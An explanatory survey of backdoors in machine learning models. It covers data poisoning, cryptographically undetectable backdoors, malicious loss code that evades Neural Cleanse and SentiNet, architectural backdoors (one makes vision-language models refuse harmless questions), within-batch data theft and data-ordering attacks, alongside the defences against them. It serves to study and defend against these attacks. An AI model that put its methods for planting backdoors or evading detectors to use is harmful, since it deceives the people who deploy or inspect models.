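# What control of training lets an attacker do that poisoned data does not, including backdoors no efficient inspector can find

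## Training, backdoors and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that a secret change to the input, called the trigger, switches on. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs but gives the answer the attacker wants when the input carries the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2017 with an attack they named BadNets. Much of the later work has dealt with data poisoners, attackers who can only add or change training examples.

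A malicious trainer controls far more than an attacker who can only poison the data. The trainer runs the training and hands over the finished model, so they can change the code, the random numbers and the weights. Results from cryptography show part of what this control adds. Under assumptions that cryptographers already rely on, the trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspector can find, where an inspector is anyone who examines a model to decide whether it has a backdoor.

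Training a model takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so organizations often hire someone else to do it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns approve or deny. Snoogle delivers a model that does this well, but keeps a secret that lets it turn any application into an approval by changing a few of the least significant bits of the amount. It sells this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. For example, Snoogle tells a customer who would be refused $20,000 to ask for $20,013 instead.

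### How training works and where an attacker can reach

The loan classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An application goes in as a list of numbers, the network multiplies and adds these using the weights, layer after layer, and a score comes out. A score above zero means approve. Training is the search for weights that make the scores good. It needs labelled examples, here past applications with the right decision for each, and a loss, which is a formula that turns the gap between score and label into a number. The loss is small for a good answer and large for a confident wrong one.

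1. Someone writes the training code or, more often, assembles it from libraries.
2. The code draws starting weights at random. Without that randomness networks tend to get stuck in poor configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.
3. The code shuffles the examples and cuts them into batches of, say, a hundred.
4. For each batch the code computes the average loss and its gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. It then moves all the weights a small step the other way: w ← w − η·g, where g is the batch's average gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
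5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the loss stops falling, and the trainer hands over the final weights.

A data poisoner can tamper only with the examples that go into step 3, but that is enough to create a working backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues on detecting backdoors, describes the BadNets recipe. The attacker chooses a target label, stamps the trigger on a random subset of the training images and relabels those images with the target. The model is then trained on the altered data. At the bank, the attacker would slip in old applications whose amounts end in 13, all marked "approve". Each batch that contains a few of them moves the weights towards linking that ending with approval. Honest applications rarely have the ending, so little in the training data moves the weights back.

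Wang and colleagues did this on four image tasks, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture and poisoning 10% to 20% of the data. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's chosen output, was between 97.0% and 99.9%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right, fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Attacks can also succeed with much less poisoned data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports several runs in which 250 mislabelled images were enough to push attack success above 90% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

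The malicious trainer can interfere at every step. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, lists the data, the randomness, the algorithm and the model itself as possible targets. It adds that just reordering the data may be enough to make a model perform badly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. Its examples for source code are the random number generator and third-party libraries, so whoever wrote a popular library could interfere with step 1 or step 2 without dealing with the bank.

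Control of training also makes data poisoning easier to tune. The trainer can adjust the learning rate and the share of poisoned data until clean accuracy and attack success are both acceptable, while an outsider who only supplies examples can at best test the attack on a copy.

Whoever plants the backdoor, someone has to submit an input containing the trigger to use it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Controlling the test input is no obstacle at a bank, because customers fill in their own forms.

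### Why testing accuracy does not help

The bank can hold back some past applications, run the delivered model on them and count the mistakes. If Snoogle had delivered a classifier that did poorly on such applications, a modest sample would expose it.

Held-out accuracy is an average over ordinary applications, so it barely reflects how the model handles the few that set off the trigger. If a share p of ordinary applications set it off by chance, N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and N at 10,000, a bank testing the model sees nothing 99% of the time. More tests would help, but the attacker chooses p and can make it far smaller. In a warm-up example, Goldwasser and colleagues use a trigger made of n secret yes-or-no conditions on the input, and show that any given input meets all of them by accident with probability 2^−n. At n = 100 that is about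 10^−30, so even a billion test applications would almost certainly all miss it. If a test did set off the trigger, the result would look like an ordinary error from a model known to be wrong a few percent of the time.

### Two families of detector

Researchers have built many tools that let an inspector do more than count mistakes. Two families of tools matter most here because they start from different evidence.

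One family tries to reconstruct the trigger. Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse starts from the thought that a backdoor is a shortcut: if a small sticker turns any traffic sign into "speed limit", then "speed limit" is unusually cheap to reach. So the method computes, for every label, the smallest change that sends everything there. It represents a candidate trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and stamps it on an image x to get x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For each label y it then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

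ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, ℓ the loss, |m| the total size of the mask, and λ a weight that the method adjusts so that more than 99% of the images flip to y. That gives one trigger size per label. The method measures how far each size lies from the median, divides by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, with a scaling constant of 1.4826), and calls a label infected if it lies on the small side with an index above 2.

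The index was above 3 for all six backdoored image models and below 2 for the clean version of each. The method did raise some false alarms. On a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the backdoor's target label and 23 others that were not targets.

An attacker can design a backdoor that this search misses. On a model for 43 traffic signs, with pictures 32 pixels across, backdoored labels did not stand out from ordinary ones when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels or when more than eight labels had backdoors. A backdoor that works only on inputs from certain classes requires a separate search over every pair of labels. *Pick your Poison* (2023) adds that the search can get stuck and miss the very patch triggers it was designed for, or can find a "trigger" for a class nobody poisoned. In one case the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, which a model should label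 "airplane" even without a backdoor. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, points out that such methods assume a fixed pattern in the input, so they fail on triggers such as a change in an image's style.

The bank has a more basic problem because its model has only two labels. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so the index is always 1 divided by 1.4826, about 0.67, whatever the model contains, and the published test could never flag the model.

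The other family looks for outliers in the model's internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's late layers produces for a given input. Tran and colleagues reason that a poisoned example has the wrong label and only the trigger explains that label, so training amplifies whatever part of the representation responds to the trigger. Their method takes all the training examples with a given label, subtracts their average representation from each one, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example's score is the square of its component along v after the subtraction. The user estimates the most examples an attacker could have added, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch.

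Tran and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples, and let σ² bound the variance of the clean and the poisoned representations in every direction. If the two group averages differ by at least σ·√(6/ε), then some cut-off along v puts all but a fraction ε of each group on its own side. At ε = 5%, the averages have to lie about eleven σ apart. They found no separation close to this in raw pixels, but the poisoned images did stand out in the learned representations. In the worst of sixteen main runs, which used planes relabelled as birds, attack success was 74.2% and the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Retraining still brought attack success down to 2.0%, against 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. In nine runs the filter caught every poisoned image.

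This method assumes that the attacker poisons the data and the user does the training. In the bank's case, Snoogle does the training. If Snoogle adds poisoned applications and does not share them with the bank, the bank will find no outliers when it scores its own records, because those records are clean.

Trigger reconstruction relies on backdoors having small triggers, and spectral signatures rely on a wide gap between clean and poisoned examples in data the user holds. Nobody has shown that every backdoor must have either property, and attackers adapt. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as cat-and-mouse games between research groups, which they attribute to the lack of a definition of an undetectable backdoor.

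### The definitions of 2022

Their definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes samples from a distribution D of labelled examples and returns a classifier h. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms.

- **Backdoor** takes the same kind of samples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk, the secret that lets its holder turn any input into a triggered one.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where the two labels are +1 and −1.

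The bound γ limits how far the altered input can be from the original, using a measure of distance that suits the problem. In the bank's case, Backdoor is what Snoogle runs in its data centre and Activate is the profile-cleaning service. If the model returns a score between −1 and 1, the holder of the key also chooses −1 or 1 as the target, and the score must be within a set distance β of it.

The backdoor is undetectable if the output of Backdoor, excluding the key, is computationally indistinguishable from the output of Train.

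An *efficient* algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the secret. The algorithm may make random choices. An algorithm that takes n³ steps is efficient, and at n = 100 it needs a million steps. Trying all 2^n possible secrets is not efficient, because it takes about 10^30 steps at n = 100 and doubling n squares that number.

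Two sources of models are *indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell which one a model came from. Give an algorithm A a model from one of the two, and let it answer 0 or 1. Its advantage is the gap between its chance of answering 1 on an honest model and its chance of answering 1 on a backdoored one:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

This gap must be negligible for every efficient A, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial in n. If the model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, an efficient inspector at the bank can tell which it is only negligibly better than by guessing at random.

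Nobody can currently prove outright that no efficient inspector could find a backdoor. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone with a working detector could use it to solve some problem that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient algorithm solves. The belief that the problem is that hard is called the *hardness assumption*. Some of the 2022 results need only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. Others assume that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem might be to find a very short step from one grid point to another. Lattice problems also underlie the encryption that standards bodies have chosen to withstand quantum computers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), whose own construction relies on lattice assumptions,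 points to the extensive scrutiny they received during that standardisation. That scrutiny is evidence for the assumptions but doesn't prove them, and a fast algorithm for the underlying problem would void the guarantee. The guarantee also concerns what happens as n grows, so on its own it doesn't show how many computer-years it would take to inspect a particular model.

Two standards of undetectability differ in how much the inspector sees. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this still holds when the inspector has the model's complete description, including its weights. In their 2026 restatement of the definition, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also give the white-box inspector the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues define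 a much weaker standard as well, in which the inspector sees only averages such as the expected loss, which is roughly what the bank's held-out test measures.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a trigger made from a digital signature meets the black-box standard for any model, and that a pattern hidden in the random weights of certain small networks meets the white-box one. The white-box guarantee covers every efficient detector, including Neural Cleanse, spectral signatures and any invented later, without the need to test each one. The black-box guarantee covers only detectors that work from the model's answers, and an inspector who examines the network itself may well find the signature check.

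### Undetectable compared with what?

The definition compares two procedures. It cannot classify individual models as honest or backdoored, because either procedure might produce the same weights. So calling a backdoor undetectable is meaningful only if Train is specified.

Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable can depend on the choice of Train, the honest training procedure used for comparison. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), the honest procedure trains a network and then obfuscates it, scrambling it cryptographically so that it computes the same function while its workings stay hidden. Because the honest networks are scrambled too, a backdoored network looks like them, and the scrambling can hide the backdoor. A bank that had ordered a plain network would immediately notice that it had received an obfuscated one. For this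 reason, Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this work are contrived.

The contract matters for the same reason. Quanta Magazine distinguishes a company that hands over its data without saying what kind of network to build from one that specifies the network and the training procedure but lacks the computers. Only the second company has a Train to compare the delivered weights with. The first has let Snoogle decide what a normal model looks like. Obfuscated code might seem odd to that company, but Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told the magazine that it would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability.

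### Can someone else use the backdoor?

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones. If Snoogle's backdoor has this property, a customer who buys a cleaned profile can post it online next to the original without helping other people clean their own. Goldwasser and colleagues define the property by comparing two attackers who both have the model. One can also ask Activate for triggered versions of any inputs it chooses, as many as an efficient algorithm has time to request. Each attacker must produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers, and the one with access to Activate may not return a triggered input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if that access raises the chance of success by no more than a negligible amount.

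A flat ban on anyone without the key finding such a pair may be impossible to satisfy, because ordinary models already have them. Small changes that make an honest model go wrong are known as adversarial examples, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give an argument for why they are hard to avoid. If each input is made of n random yes-or-no answers and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, then almost every input lies within roughly √n flipped answers of one the classifier gets wrong. The lecture notes do state non-replicability as a flat ban, but only on attackers who have the model and have seen no triggered inputs. This version differs from the original requirement, since a backdoor that anyone could copy from a single triggered input might still satisfy this version.

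Being hard to find and being hard to copy are separate properties. The signature backdoor is hard to copy but only black-box undetectable. Its inventors call the white-box backdoor "highly replicable", since anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can work out the key. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

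Bogdanov and colleagues found that the 2022 definition of undetectability also doesn't guarantee that the key gives its holder any advantage. In the lattice-based version of the white-box construction, an efficient attacker who has never seen the key can find better adversarial examples than the key provides, so Snoogle's customers would have no reason to pay for its help. They propose measuring a backdoor's strength as a ratio that compares the best any efficient outsider can do with what the key holder can do, and counting the key as an advantage only when that ratio is above 1.

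## Tampering with the training code

A bank that does not trust Snoogle can train the classifier itself, on its own records and machines, but it will still use other people's code. Much of that code comes from open-source libraries with dozens of contributors, and the part that computes the loss handles the model, the examples and the labels at every step. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker who changes only this part can plant a backdoor in a model that the user trains on clean data.

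The attack is called blind because the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the networks people are likely to use, but never sees the training examples, the learning rate, the code as it runs or the finished model. A malicious trainer has access to all of these, so they can do whatever the blind attacker does more easily.

### A second loss inside the first

Once the code has computed the ordinary loss for a batch, the malicious version makes altered copies of some examples in it. One function adds the trigger to the input and another supplies the label the attacker wants. If the backdoor should turn any photograph into a "hen", the first function overlays a few pixels and the second always returns "hen". The code runs the model on these copies, computes a second loss that is small when the model gives the attacker's answers, and hands back a weighted sum in place of the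 true loss:

ℓ = α₀·ℓ_main + α₁·ℓ_backdoor + α₂·ℓ_evasion

An optional evasion term makes the model look normal to a particular detector. The rest of the training code is unchanged and trains on the summed loss as usual. The altered copies of training examples exist only in memory, so an audit of the dataset does not find them.

Choosing the coefficients is the hard part, because the main loss and the backdoor loss reward different labels for nearly identical images. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, clean accuracy drops and someone may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the network, and a blind attacker, unlike a malicious trainer, cannot measure the result or change the code once it is in use.

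The code therefore sets the coefficients while training runs, with a published method for training one model on several objectives, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It computes the gradient g of each loss separately and finds the coefficients, none negative and all adding up to 1, that minimise

‖α₀·g_main + α₁·g_backdoor + α₂·g_evasion‖²

Suppose a toy network has two weights and no evasion term, with a main gradient of (3, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 1). With weight α on the main loss, the combined gradient is (3α, 1 − α). Its squared length, 9α² + (1 − α)², is smallest at α = 0.1, which gives (0.3, 0.9). A small step against this combined gradient lowers both losses at the same rate, because the combined gradient's inner product with each of the original gradients is 0.9. The steeper loss gets the smaller weight, so it can't dominate the update. If no step would lower every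 loss at once, the shortest combination is zero.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how much automatic balancing helps on a model that reads handwritten two-digit numbers. One trigger made the model return the sum of the digits and another their product, so that a 73 became 10 or 21. Fixed, equal coefficients gave 94.5% clean accuracy, 93.1% on sums and 94.0% on products. Automatic balancing gave 96.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%. It improved clean accuracy by about 1.6 points, less than the "at least 3%" the paper states, so equal coefficients would have worked fairly well here. Automatic balancing matters most to an attacker who cannot check whether a guess worked.

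### What the blind attack planted

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Another experiment used a model that counts faces, and another used a model that judges whether a film review is positive.

| Main task | Trigger | Clean accuracy, without → with attack | Accuracy on the backdoor task, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
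| ImageNet, further training of an existing model | nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | one pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | toy placed in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Counting faces | one pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | a director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

During training, the code drew the toy, an Android figure, as green and yellow rectangles. The researchers then tested the model on photographs they had taken of the real toy in a zoo.

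The face counter normally answers "1", "2", "3", "4" or "5 or more". When one particular pixel is switched off, these outputs instead encode which of four chosen people is in the photograph, or that none of them is. An attacker who sees only a building's published attendance figures could in principle learn who was there. The backdoor is right 62% of the time, although more than 22,000 of the training images show none of the four. The malicious code has to identify the people in each training photograph, either by reading the image's metadata or by running its own face recogniser, so this attack takes much more preparation than the one that makes a classifier answer "hen".

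In the review experiment, the code replaced a random part of some reviews with the name Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time, and labelled them positive. Afterwards the model gave a positive rating to almost any review that mentioned him, including scathing ones from the original dataset. The attacker does not have to submit any reviews, because other people write the trigger into theirs. NIST notes that a backdoor attack usually requires control of the test data too, so this attack is an exception. At the bank, the trigger could be the name of an employer.

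The attack takes extra time and memory because each attacked batch needs another pass through the model and two further gradient computations. The code can avoid most of this by waiting until the loss has nearly stopped falling, or by attacking a tenth of the batches and replacing half the examples in each. With the second method, the review model's clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. Someone timing the training would notice the attack only if they knew how long an unmodified run should take on the same hardware with the same settings, and nobody has published those times for many popular libraries.

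### Getting past the detectors of 2020

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the nine-pixel "hen" backdoor against one representative of each of three kinds of defence.

To get past Neural Cleanse, the malicious loss code runs the detector's search for a small patch during training and penalizes the model for mislabeling images that carry the patch the search finds. After this training, Neural Cleanse recovered a larger patch from the backdoored model than from a clean one, so the model did not look suspicious. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 points, and the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time.

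SentiNet, another detector, finds the region of an image that most influences the answer and pastes it into other images. If those images all switch to the same label, the region is probably a trigger. The evasion term for SentiNet penalises the model for relying on different regions in triggered and ordinary images. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, and the backdoor again worked more than 99.9% of the time.

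The third defence, gradient shaping, limits the size of each gradient and adds noise, so that a few unusual examples cannot move the weights far. With settings that stopped a data poisoner who had altered 1% of the examples, the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The malicious code adds its loss to every batch, so triggered examples are not unusual.

The paper's claim to evade "any known defense" is broader than these three tests on one trigger and one network can support. It does not test outlier filters such as spectral signatures, and relies instead on the user's dataset being clean.

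### What a reviewer could catch

The attack is in readable source code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that inspection can find it. In 2020, however, the tests that came with three of the most popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

One proposed defense is to check training against a trusted record of the computation. To calculate gradients, training software already keeps a graph of every operation that led from the inputs to the loss. A hidden second loss requires another pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would build the correct graph once, check it and sign it, and the training software would compare each step's graph with the signed copy. It has to check every step because the backdoor can take hold even when the code attacks only some batches. Counting calls to the loss function is not enough, since malicious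 code can do the arithmetic itself.

This fails if the attacker controls more than the loss code. Snoogle, which runs all of the training, could show the bank a clean graph and train with a different one, so the bank would need proof that Snoogle trained honestly.

Real attackers have since reached the same software by other routes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a component of the test builds of PyTorch, a leading machine learning library, and the installer gave the public index priority. The package stole usernames, environment variables and files from users' home directories. It did not tamper with models, but code that can read a user's files on a training machine could probably alter the loss too.

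*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses malicious training code to make a model reveal which records it was trained on. The code ties each training record to a secret artificial one. An attacker who can only query the finished model can then check whether a record was used by testing for its artificial counterpart.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is not blind at all. The malicious code is an extension to a runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on particular hardware. In the widely used ONNX Runtime, such an extension can read and change the gradients after the training code computes them and before the weights are updated. An accomplice adds to the training data a poisoned image with a faint signal spread across it. When the extension detects the signal, it amplifies that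 image's gradient and replays it in later batches. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 used hundreds of poisoned images.

Reviewing the loss code would not reveal this attack. The signed graph does not help either, because that defence relies on only the loss code being hostile, and such extensions are meant to optimise the graph. Signing the package proves where it came from but does not show what it does to gradients. How much the extension can reach depends on the software, and PyTorch exposes less to outside code than ONNX Runtime does.

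The attack can also come after training. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that aims to produce a model whose trigger has no effect until a compiler, the program that translates a model for efficient use on given hardware, has processed it. An inspector who tested only the version delivered by the trainer would miss the backdoor.

### Backdoors in the model's definition

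If the bank discovered malicious loss code, it could remove the backdoor by deleting the weights and training again with clean code. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that a backdoor can survive retraining if it is hidden in the architecture, which defines the operations a network performs and how they connect. Developers often copy an architecture from a public repository and train their own weights for it.

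Their trigger was a small black-and-white checkerboard. They added a direct connection from the input image to a late layer, carrying the quantity

A = avg(e^(βx) − δ)^α · avg(e^(−βx) − δ)^α

In this formula, x is the pixel brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, avg is the average over a three-by-three square of pixels, and α, β and δ are constants. White pixels make the first factor large and black pixels make the second large, so the product is very large only where both occur close together. The formula adds almost nothing to the late layer for an ordinary image, but for a checkerboard it adds enough to overwhelm the layer's normal values. It contains no weights, so training cannot change it.

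On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 models had 80.2% clean accuracy, against 81.4% for an unmodified network, and 10% accuracy on triggered images, the same as guessing among ten classes. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the same architecture on celebrity faces. The architectural backdoor survived this, while backdoors planted with poisoned data did not. The retrained model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith, but the attacker had not chosen that label, since this design could only make the model fail. A defender could also reject any network with a direct path from the raw input to its late layers.

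Two years later Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They built trigger detectors out of logic gates, using only additions, subtractions and a function that returns a number's sign. Such gates can test for any pattern. Suppose d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and replace a network f with

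f*(x) = f(x)·(1 − d(x))

The output is zero on any triggered input, whatever the weights of f are. No gradient flows back from such an input, so training on triggered examples can't teach the network to compensate. The backdoor therefore survives any amount of retraining. Other versions raise the score of a label the attacker chooses.

The team built twelve types of backdoor and tested them on CIFAR-10. All had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. The median type added nine lines to the model's definition and made the model 5.4% slower, although one type made it more than a hundred times slower. With the same random numbers, the backdoored networks trained to exactly the same weights as clean ones, so an inspector who looked only at the weights would find no difference. The backdoors are still not white-box undetectable, because the complete description of the model includes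 the operations that implement them.

People often miss a backdoor in the code that defines a model. Langford and colleagues told 11 students and researchers that a model's definition might contain a backdoor and gave them two minutes with each file. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of the cases where there was one, and often suspected harmless code. In January 2024 the team also tried two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found none of six backdoors, while Google's Bard found many of them but also flagged harmless code.

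In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the human test with 14 practitioners and larger models that take both images and text. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. Before any warning, most participants preferred the backdoored version of both models. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors and nobody found the other. Both studies are small, and both teams treat their results as anecdotal or qualitative evidence. The conditions favoured the reviewers, though, because they had only a handful of files to read rather than a whole repository.

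The 2026 backdoor can also control behaviour such as refusal. When a chosen word appears in the prompt, the network adds a fixed vector s to one layer's representation. To get s, the attacker averages that layer's representations over prompts that produce the wanted behaviour, subtracts the average over ordinary prompts and scales the difference. For refusals, 32 pairs of prompts were enough. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every harmless question in two test sets and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused at least 98.7%. Another version made the models identify other makes of car as BMWs when the prompt contained the word "car".

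Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that measures how much the representation changes from layer to layer and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of clean inputs. It caught all 500 triggered prompts on the Qwen model, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. On an image-search model it caught 92.4%, with false alarms on 9.9%. It reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot show that a model is safe before deployment. Langford and colleagues suggest adding small trainable layers before and after a downloaded network to distort the trigger before it reaches the backdoor. In their tests this disrupted the backdoors and preserved accuracy. Such remedies are hard to compare because, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark labels the malicious parts of backdoored architectures in detail.

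### Leaks between users in one batch

A changed architecture can also harm people who never submit a trigger. Servers process several users' requests at once, as rows of one array. In an ordinary network, each row's output depends only on that row's input, whatever the weights are. A data poisoner can change only the weights, so poisoned data cannot make such a network pass information between users. Some mixture-of-experts models, which route inputs to specialised parts of the network, are an exception because their routing depends on the whole batch.

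Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added operations that move numbers between rows. A small detector in the first layer checks whether a prompt starts with the trigger. The attacker can then do one of three things to another user in the same batch:

- **Get:** receive a copy of the other user's answer.
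- **Set:** replace the other user's answer with the attacker's.
- **Steer:** push the model's internal representation of the other user's request in a chosen direction.

The first two are plain copying and work whenever the detector fires. Neither reveals what the other user asked, because the copying happens after the model has started processing the question. Steering can reveal the question by making the model repeat it before answering. With steering added at the best layer, Gemma-2B repeated the question in 88% of tests, Apertus-8B in 99% and Qwen2-VL-2B in all of them, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. At the worst layer, Gemma-2B did so in only 7%, but an attacker can test every layer in advance. The attacker does not control who shares the batch, so eavesdropping on whoever happens to be there is much easier than targeting a particular person.

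Küchler and colleagues' checker provides a provable defence against this kind of backdoor. It gives each user a number and tracks the numbers through every operation in the model. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. If both are 3, only user 3 could have influenced the value. If they differ, at least two users could have. When the model combines two values, the checker keeps the lower minimum and the higher maximum, so a mixture of users' data can never look like a single user's again. If every output carries only its own user's number, the model cannot leak data between users through its calculations. The check takes less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models they tried.

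Run on 1,680 public model files in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, the checker proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050; it needs fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof also covers only the input size tested, and a backdoor could activate only at another size, so a bank would have to check every version it deploys.

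All 269 leaks came from dynamic quantisation, not from an attacker. This technique speeds up a model by rounding its internal numbers to a coarser scale. The scale depends on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's numbers affect how the model rounds everyone else's. Küchler and colleagues thought this might be difficult to exploit. A year later, the attack in *Quantamination* (2026) recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, in another user's text. The attacker only had to share a batch with the victim and see the probability the model gave to its top choice of token. The vulnerable settings include a default in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. A malicious provider could therefore create a leak between users by choosing a common speed setting, and a reviewer who searched for added code would find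 none.

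## Tampering with the order of the data and the random numbers

A bank that has checked every line of its training code and every operation in the network still has to trust the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls the batches can ruin a model, or plant a backdoor in it, without changing any example or label. The attacker doesn't need to touch the training code, because the data passes through the operating system, the disk and the software that fetches data ahead of time before it reaches the model.

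The attacker can tamper in three ways:

- **Reordering batches.** Each batch keeps its random contents, but the attacker chooses which comes next.
- **Reshuffling examples.** The attacker moves examples between batches. Each one still appears exactly once per epoch, which is one pass through the data.
- **Replacing batches.** The attacker fills batches with whatever examples suit the purpose, so some repeat and others never appear.

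An audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. Counting how often the model saw each example would reveal replacement, but not the other cases. The backdoor relies on replacement, so it does more than reorder the data.

### Why the order matters

Plain gradient descent, run over N batches with learning rate η, ends at

w_end = w − η·Σ g_j + η²·Σ_{k<j} H_j·g_k + smaller terms

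Here g_j is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights w, and the matrix H_j describes how that gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the ones before it.

Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on two batches, whose losses are (w − 1)²/2 and 3(w + 1)²/2. Training on them in that order moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. The reverse order moves it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The final weights differ by only 0.06, but an attacker can push the weight in the same direction at every step of a long training run.

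Computing the second sum for a real network would take a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues sort by loss instead, since large errors usually mean large gradients. The attacker watches for one epoch, then supplies the data from low loss to high, from high to low, or alternating between the two ends. A white-box attacker, such as a malicious trainer, reads the losses directly from the model. A black-box attacker sees only the data and trains a smaller stand-in model to estimate the losses.

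On CIFAR-10, an undisturbed network reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches of 32 examples lowered this to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker reshuffled individual examples instead, the best accuracy was 31%, reached in the first epoch, while the attacker was only observing. After that, the model did little better than chance. Reordering batches does less damage because averaging over a batch evens out the differences between examples.

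The reordering result is weaker than it looks because it comes from runs that replayed the batches recorded in the first epoch. When the batches changed every epoch, as they do in ordinary training, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. On a news classifier, it changed accuracy by less than a point either way.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, also got a small effect from order alone. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and moved 100 images to the start of training, choosing them to lower the weights of one layer until its neurons stopped responding. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.0%, against 95.9% without the attack. They ran each setting only once, and moving 50 images did less damage than moving 20, so part of the difference may be noise.

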